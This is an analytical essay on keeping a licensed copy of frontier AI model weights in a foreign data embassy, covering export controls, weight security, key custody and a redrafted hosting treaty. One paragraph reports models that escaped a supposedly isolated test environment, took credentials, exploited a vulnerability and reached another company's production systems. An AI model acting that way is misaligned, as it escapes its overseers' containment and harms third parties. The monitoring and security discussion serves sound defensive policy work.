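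Applying export controls to remote use of a model is legally doubtful, because a user who types a question and reads the answer never receives the model. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that calling this an export is a considerable stretch, and the first lawsuit making a similar argument followed on 23 June. Rozenshtein's *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026) finds the government's authority plausible but agrees that export controls have not traditionally covered the use of American software over the internet.

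This doubt would not help a state that wanted the weights themselves. Rozenshtein calls weights the "cleanest fit" for export controls, since they are the technology, and according to Harvard Law Review, giving somebody access to weights probably counts as releasing technology. So the American government has a stronger legal case for stopping a national copy than it had for stopping the service in June. No standing rule puts weights on the control list, because the Trump administration rescinded in May 2025 the rule that would have done so. But the June letter took effect the day it arrived, so a government could not count on having time to collect its copy.

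If a state had already held a licensed copy of Fable 5 in Luxembourg on 12 June, the copy would have kept working. The letter was addressed to Anthropic, and the 2017 agreement would have barred Luxembourg from entering the room to remove the file. Anthropic would probably have had to stop sending updates and technical help. The United States claims that its export rules apply when somebody moves a controlled item from one foreign country to another, so sending the weights from Luxembourg to Tallinn might have needed a licence too.

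Open models are much harder to block. The developer's government can block the next version but not the one already on a ministry's disks. American export rules exempt software that is already widely available, and no government can collect every downloaded copy. Transformer's *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer* observed at the time that an export control works only on something that is in one place. Chinese developers released strong open models within days of the order.

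A government that asked an American company for a licensed copy today could not find out in advance whether Washington would allow it. According to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, the administration reportedly finished a framework for frontier models in early August but declined to publish it. Conner (2026) asks in *The Many Open Questions* whether the framework prevents companies from sharing models with foreign governments.

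### Keeping weights secret while they run

If a state obtained a licensed copy, the developer would want it kept at least as safe as the original. According to Irregular's *Securing AI Model Weights*, most work on protecting weights starts from a 2024 RAND report, which identified 38 ways to attack them and defined five levels of security. *Security*, a talk on the website of the research organisation FAR.AI, explains the levels. Level 1 can stop amateurs, level 3 protects against criminal syndicates and dishonest insiders, and level 5 is for a developer that a state's hackers have made their top priority. The speaker leaves out open weights as "a whole other situation".

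A copy of a frontier model in a foreign data centre would be a target for the most capable states, so it would need something like level 5, the highest security level. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues published the first version of a standard for this level, *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, in May 2026. They claim only that a system at this level "could plausibly thwart" the world's best-equipped attackers. IFP's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposes a national American programme to reach it, covering hardware, software, staff and buildings. If the United States needs a national programme to protect its own laboratories, a rented room in Luxembourg is unlikely to meet the standard soon. Article 4 of the 2017 agreement requires only the protection Luxembourg gives itself.

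Disk encryption does not protect weights or registers while they are in use, so the developer would want processors that keep their memory encrypted and run the model in a sealed area called a trusted execution environment. The developer delivers the weights encrypted. Before they can run, the chip sends a signed report of exactly which software it has loaded. If the report is satisfactory, whoever holds the decryption key sends that key to the chip, which decrypts the weights inside the sealed area. Even the technician who maintains the server should not be able to read them.

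*AI Security Priorities* considers this insufficient for some highly sensitive national security uses. It recommends work on special hardware that would guard the weights more strictly, and suggests that such hardware could also let one country prove to another how it was using a model. The hardware would be ideal for a national copy, but it is a research goal, so a ministry cannot order it yet.

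*CloakLM* tries to protect weights with software instead, by disguising how they are laid out in a chip's memory. This suits a model in everyday use, because its weights stay the same over millions of requests and often run on rented or shared machines. It makes theft harder but not impossible, and the paper leaves protection during training for later work. Developers also cannot rely on the size of the file to slow a thief, because *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (2026) found that compression can greatly shorten the time needed to smuggle weights out over a network.

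Even with perfect hardware, the developer and the state would still disagree about who should hold the key. If the developer has to approve every start, the weights stay secret, but the state cannot use its copy once the developer stops approving. When the Commerce Department told Anthropic to withdraw the service on 12 June, it could also have told the company to withhold the keys. If the state holds the key, it can run the model whatever the US government decides, but the developer has to trust the state not to misuse the key or lose it to a spy.

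A compromise might be a key that works for a fixed period without fresh approval, if the hardware had a tamper-proof clock. A seven-month key would cover the time that open models needed to catch up, by the AI Security Institute's estimate, and would have lasted more than ten times as long as the June order. A state that chose an open model from the start would not need the developer's approval.

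## The agreement rewritten for a national copy of model weights

Suppose state A, a small country, depends on a closed AI model for its tax office and hospitals, and the model's developer is a company in state C. A persuades the company to license it a copy of the weights, and keeps the copy in a government data centre in B, a friendly state, along with the chips to run it. A and B use the 2017 agreement as their first draft. The redraft below is also invented, as nobody seems to have proposed such a treaty.

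Others have proposed parts of the idea. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026), in *Sovereign by necessity?*, come closest. They advise states without a leading developer to store fallback models locally, with enough computing capacity to run them, and to negotiate assured access to the best models with the state that produces them. But they would ideally run the fallback models at home, and they mostly mean open models. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) suggests that allied states could train a model together and then securely transfer the weights to licensed companies or agencies in each country. The World Economic Forum's framework and G42's commercial offer put AI systems abroad under agreements between governments, but nothing published about either includes a promise to give the client state the weights.

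The table goes through the 2017 agreement in order.

| Article | A can keep | A and B should rewrite |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Definitions | The distinction between the room and the rest of the building | Equipment and data |
| 2. The premises | Access for A's representative | Power and cooling |
| 3. Inviolability | The ban on entry | What counts as an emergency |
| 4. Protection | The duty to guard the room | The standard |
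| 5. Immunity | Immunity from every form of legal process | Rented chips and contractors |
| 6. Archives and communications | Encryption and couriers | Weights and remote intrusion |
| 7. Limits on use | The ban on misuse | The right to run a model, and a way to check its use |
| 8. Disputes | Binding arbitration | Speed |
| 9. Amendments | The procedure for the main text | A technical annex that is easier to change |
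| 10. Representative and termination | 24 months' notice, and handover only to A's representative | Successors, and erasing the weights |

No article covers C's export law, the developer's licence or the supply of newer versions. A and B could add one, but it would not bind C or the developer.

### What still works

The ban on entry protects a model just as well as a register, so A should keep it word for word. The handover rule matters more for a model than for a register, because B might want the model for itself. The rule should also reassure the developer, since it bars B from passing the weights to a local company or another government.

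The terms for ending the agreement need to change. Luxembourg's duty to look after unclaimed archives makes sense for a land register, because the copy might be the last one. The developer of a closed model still has the original and would not want B to keep a spare for decades. The redraft would therefore let A erase the weights at any time and require B to destroy the disks if no representative had appeared within a year of termination. A would lose little, because open models would probably have overtaken the copy by then.

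### What A and B would rewrite

If A rented its AI chips, the 2017 definitions would arguably leave the weights loaded into the chips' memory unprotected. Data count as protected only if they are stored "on the equipment", and rented chips do not count as equipment. A copy on A's own disk in the next rack would still be protected. Article 5 leaves another gap, because it covers equipment "required to operate the data centre", and a data centre can operate without AI chips.

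The Red Cross agreement solves most of this. It covers machines that store or process data, whoever owns them, and Raab-Gray and Marelli quote a list of examples that includes virtual machines and network devices. A could also define archives more broadly, as all data, software and model weights that A stores or processes, or that others store or process for it, whoever owns them. The words "for it" are needed because the developer's engineers might install the weights, and the 2017 text protects only what "the Republic of Estonia" stores. The definition would also cover the questions officials ask the model and the answers they get.

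A should also borrow the Red Cross's ban on cyber interference and its limited immunity for contractors, though the immunity would not bind C's courts.

Article 2 provides for premises "in full working condition", which might mean a few racks for a backup site, but a large model needs more. Woodward and Rogoyski report that the Chinese company Moonshot AI recommends at least 64 AI chips for its open model Kimi K3. At 14 kilowatts for every eight chips, those would draw 112 kilowatts before cooling. The redraft should state how much power the model needs and forbid B to cut A's supply during a shortage by more than it cuts its own ministries' supply. Article 4 should require a published security standard and outside audits, because the protection B gives its own data centres may be too weak for a leading model.

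Article 7 would define the permitted purpose as storing, running and adapting models for A's public services. This would make clear that the room is not only for storage. It would also rule out selling access to the model, a restriction the developer would insist on anyway.

Disputes need a much faster procedure. When the US Commerce Department restricted Anthropic's models in June 2026, it gave the company 90 minutes to comply, according to HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026). Under Article 8, a host that refuses to appoint an arbitrator can delay the tribunal for about three months. A and B could instead name a standing arbitrator and two deputies when they sign. The arbitrator could give binding interim orders within 48 hours, and until then B would have to leave the power, access and connections as they were. If B cut the power anyway, the arbitrator couldn't restore it, but B's ministers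 would know within two days that they were breaking the treaty.

Details such as the number of chips belong in an annex that the two IT authorities can change by exchanging letters, since chips change faster than parliaments ratify amendments. Before moving any data, A should also check whether B's constitution lets courts apply a treaty directly. The Baker Botts lawyers writing in Bloomberg Law warn that some constitutions do not.

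### What B cannot promise

American export rules apply to "All U.S. origin items wherever located", according to the Bureau of Industry and Security, which administers them. If C had a similar rule, the copy would remain subject to C's law even in a room that B's police could not enter. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) reports that the June letter required a licence for exports, re-exports and transfers within a country. Under such an order, A might need C's permission even to transfer the weights between organisations inside B.

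C's rules could also determine which host A should choose. In January 2025 the United States announced that it would normally refuse licences to export the most advanced closed weights. *BIS Announces New Regulatory Framework for AI* lists the exceptions, which included Belgium and the Netherlands but not Luxembourg or Estonia. The government rescinded the rule in May 2025. If it had stayed in force, Luxembourg would have been a poor host for American weights, despite having the most experience of hosting data embassies, and Belgium would have been a much better one.

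A therefore needs a separate agreement with C. It would license this particular copy for storage in B, return to A and transfer to a named reserve host, and C would agree not to revoke the licence for a fixed period. Woodward and Rogoyski suggest assurances like those that states negotiate for energy and defence supplies, with published criteria for restrictions, advance consultation, remedies, and exceptions for allies. Their example of Galileo is a good reason not to rely too much on such assurances. Europe paid for this satellite navigation system of its own, despite decades of alliance with the United States, because assurances about access to the American one were never fully credible.

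The developer must also agree. *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (2024) argues that copyright may not cover weights, since the training process, not a human author, sets their values. The developer would then depend heavily on its contract with A and on keeping the weights secret. But if A broke the contract, the treaty would stop the developer from using B's courts to seize the disks. Stronger protection for A's copy therefore makes the licence harder to enforce and gives the developer less reason to grant one. A could offer to arbitrate licence disputes with the developer directly, and to pay a large sum if it lost.

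A developer that hosts its own model can also monitor use, limit the number of requests, update the safeguards and cut off a customer who abuses the model. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) points out that the developer loses all these powers over a copy once somebody has downloaded the weights. A would have to take over some of this work, for example by running the developer's classifiers and keeping logs. In return, A should ask for a decryption key that works for a fixed period. No contract can oblige the developer to disobey C, so A must be able to keep the model running without the developer's help.

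Newer versions are harder to obtain. Under the licence, the developer could promise A each version on the day it goes on sale in C. The Economist's *How nations can secure Artificial Intelligence* raises the possibility of deals in which developers, in return for data centres, promise a country the same models as America gets. A small state has little to offer in such a deal, although A and B together might have more. C could still block a delivery. Uppsala University (2026) describes the strongest cyber capability available to Europe as one that a private company grants and a foreign government licenses and can revoke. A therefore needs both a promise from the developer to deliver new versions and one from C to allow the deliveries.

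### An occupation, and an order from C

If a neighbour occupied A, the redraft would work fairly well. It would require the precautions that the 2017 text only permits, such as a representative abroad with agreed successors. The government in exile could keep using the model as long as officials outside A held the key. It would also need its registers, because the model could draft a letter about a pension but wouldn't contain the records of who is owed one.

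C would probably help, since it would not want the occupier to get a leading model. But B and C might recognise different governments. B would then admit one government's engineers to the room, while the developer, following C's law, sent new keys and versions to the other. The licence and the treaty should therefore name the same representative and successors.

If C ordered the developer to disable A's copy, the treaty would matter much less than the key. If the developer had to approve every start, the model would stop at the next restart, and B would not have broken any promise. If A held a seven-month key, the model could run for up to seven months, and B could not enter the room to stop it.

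An order in the same terms as the June letter might not forbid this, because a file that stays in the same room with the same holder is not obviously an export, a re-export or a transfer. But C could write a broader order, so A should not count on that reading. C could also threaten to cut A off from every other model and chip that C's companies sell. A would then have to decide whether a few more months with an ageing model were worth that risk. Realistically, A would gain enough time to test an open model and switch to it.

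### B's regulator asks to inspect the model

B might have a safety regulator that wants to know what the model can do and what A uses it for. Under the 2017 agreement, A could refuse to answer, because Article 7 bans misuse but gives the host no right to check.

A would have good reasons to refuse. An inspector who can read the weights can copy them, and reading the questions would show the inspector what worries A's government. The regulator might also be acting for C. If B could enter whenever it had a good reason, B would decide which reasons were good, so inviolability would give A very little protection.

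B's interest is real, though. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that several of its models, running with reduced safeguards, had got out of a test environment that the company believed was isolated. As Woodward and Rogoyski recount, the models obtained credentials, found an unknown vulnerability and reached the production systems of another company, Hugging Face. If something similar happened in A's room, B's networks might be the first reached, and foreign victims would complain to B. The drafters in 2017 could leave Article 7 without any means of checking because a land register cannot break into other systems.

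A trial in Britain suggests a way to test a model without seeing its weights. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (2025) describes how OpenMined, which develops privacy tools, set up the trial with Anthropic and the government's AI Safety Institute. They put a model and a secret set of biology questions into a secure enclave, a sealed computing environment. The institute could not see the weights, and Anthropic could see the code that put the questions to the model but not the questions themselves. After setup, the test took less than two hours. B's regulator could test A's model in the same way without entering the room, if the method can be scaled up to the largest models.

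Such a test shows what a model can do, but not what A does with it. A model that can break into a power station might be used only to answer tax questions. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) explains that monitoring use is difficult because the monitor has to cover every running copy, and suggests keeping the weights in a few places. A's room is unusually easy to monitor because it is a single site with a known number of chips. The chips could send B signed reports showing that the developer's classifiers were running and how many requests they had blocked, without revealing the requests. A might still run an unreported copy on other chips, so B should compare the reports with the room's electricity meter. This should catch large-scale misuse, but would miss small amounts.

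If A refused the test, B could go to the standing arbitrator, who could order A to disconnect the model from outside networks until the test took place, but could not order A to open the door.

The agreement needs a separate rule for emergencies. If a model in A's room were attacking B's electricity grid, B could plausibly use the emergency exception in Article 3 to send people in, and they might leave with a disk. The redraft should let B cut the data cable instead, for up to 48 hours, or longer if the arbitrator agrees. Article 6 would need an exception for this, because it currently forbids any restriction on communications. B could then stop an attack quickly without learning anything about the model. A would face some risk of a false alarm, but that seems reasonable in exchange for a host's willingness to take the model at all.

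So the regulator would get test results and a count of blocked requests, but could not enter the site or access the weights. Some hosts will want more. The Tony Blair Institute advises host governments to define in advance which kinds of foreign system they will accept, and B could reasonably decline to host a model that is good at hacking.

### Pressure on B, and two years' notice

C might ask B to cut the power or let C's agents erase the disks. The redraft would forbid B to do either and require it to tell A about any such request within a day. But B's own ministries may use the same developer's models, and C could threaten to cut them off. No other state could make that threat against Luxembourg when Luxembourg agreed to host Estonia's registers.

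B would be unlikely to force its way into the room, but it could take months to approve a replacement chip, since the 2017 text lets the host's IT authority help decide which equipment comes in. The redraft could make approval automatic after 30 days. Suppliers might also withdraw without pressure from B. According to a Bloomberg Law article by Baker Botts lawyers, if a state under a comprehensive American embargo has a data embassy in a country that is not under embargo, sending data or money or providing services could still cause serious legal difficulties. If C imposed such an embargo on A, the company that maintained the chips might stop coming. The service would then get worse, even though C probably still couldn't enter the room.

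If B gave notice to end the agreement, all the protections would continue for 24 months. Open models would probably overtake A's current copy long before then, so A would need the two years mainly to find another room with enough power and to move or replace the chips.

Copying the weights to a new host would take minutes, but C might have to license the move, so it could veto A's choice of host even if B had done nothing wrong. The agreement with C should therefore name a reserve host from the start, so that A would lose very little when B left. Without a reserve host, A might have to erase the copy and start again with an open model.

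### One host or two

A second copy in another host state would keep a fire or a hostile government in B from leaving A without its model, but an order from C could still stop both copies. Suppose, for illustration, that in any year C has a 5 per cent chance of stopping every copy, and that each host independently has a 2 per cent chance of failing. With one host, A's chance of losing the model that year is 1 − 0.95 × 0.98, or about 6.9 per cent. With two, it is 1 − 0.95 × (1 − 0.02²), or about 5.0 per cent, and nearly all of that remaining risk comes from C.

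It also roughly doubles the chance of a leak. A gets the extra safety while the developer bears most of the extra risk, so the developer would probably refuse or charge a lot. C would object for the same reason.

The second site would be expensive as well. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that the infrastructure to run models for a government and its critical services costs from tens of millions to the low hundreds of millions of dollars. A second host would also require another treaty and give C another government to pressure.

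A could store a second copy in encrypted form and keep the key elsewhere. This would protect against a fire in B with much less risk of a leak, but A would still need chips to run the copy. A better use of a second site would be to run an open model, ideally one from a developer outside C, because neither a leak nor an order to the closed model's developer would do it much harm. A's staff could use the open model for routine work, so they would already know how to run it if the closed one stopped.
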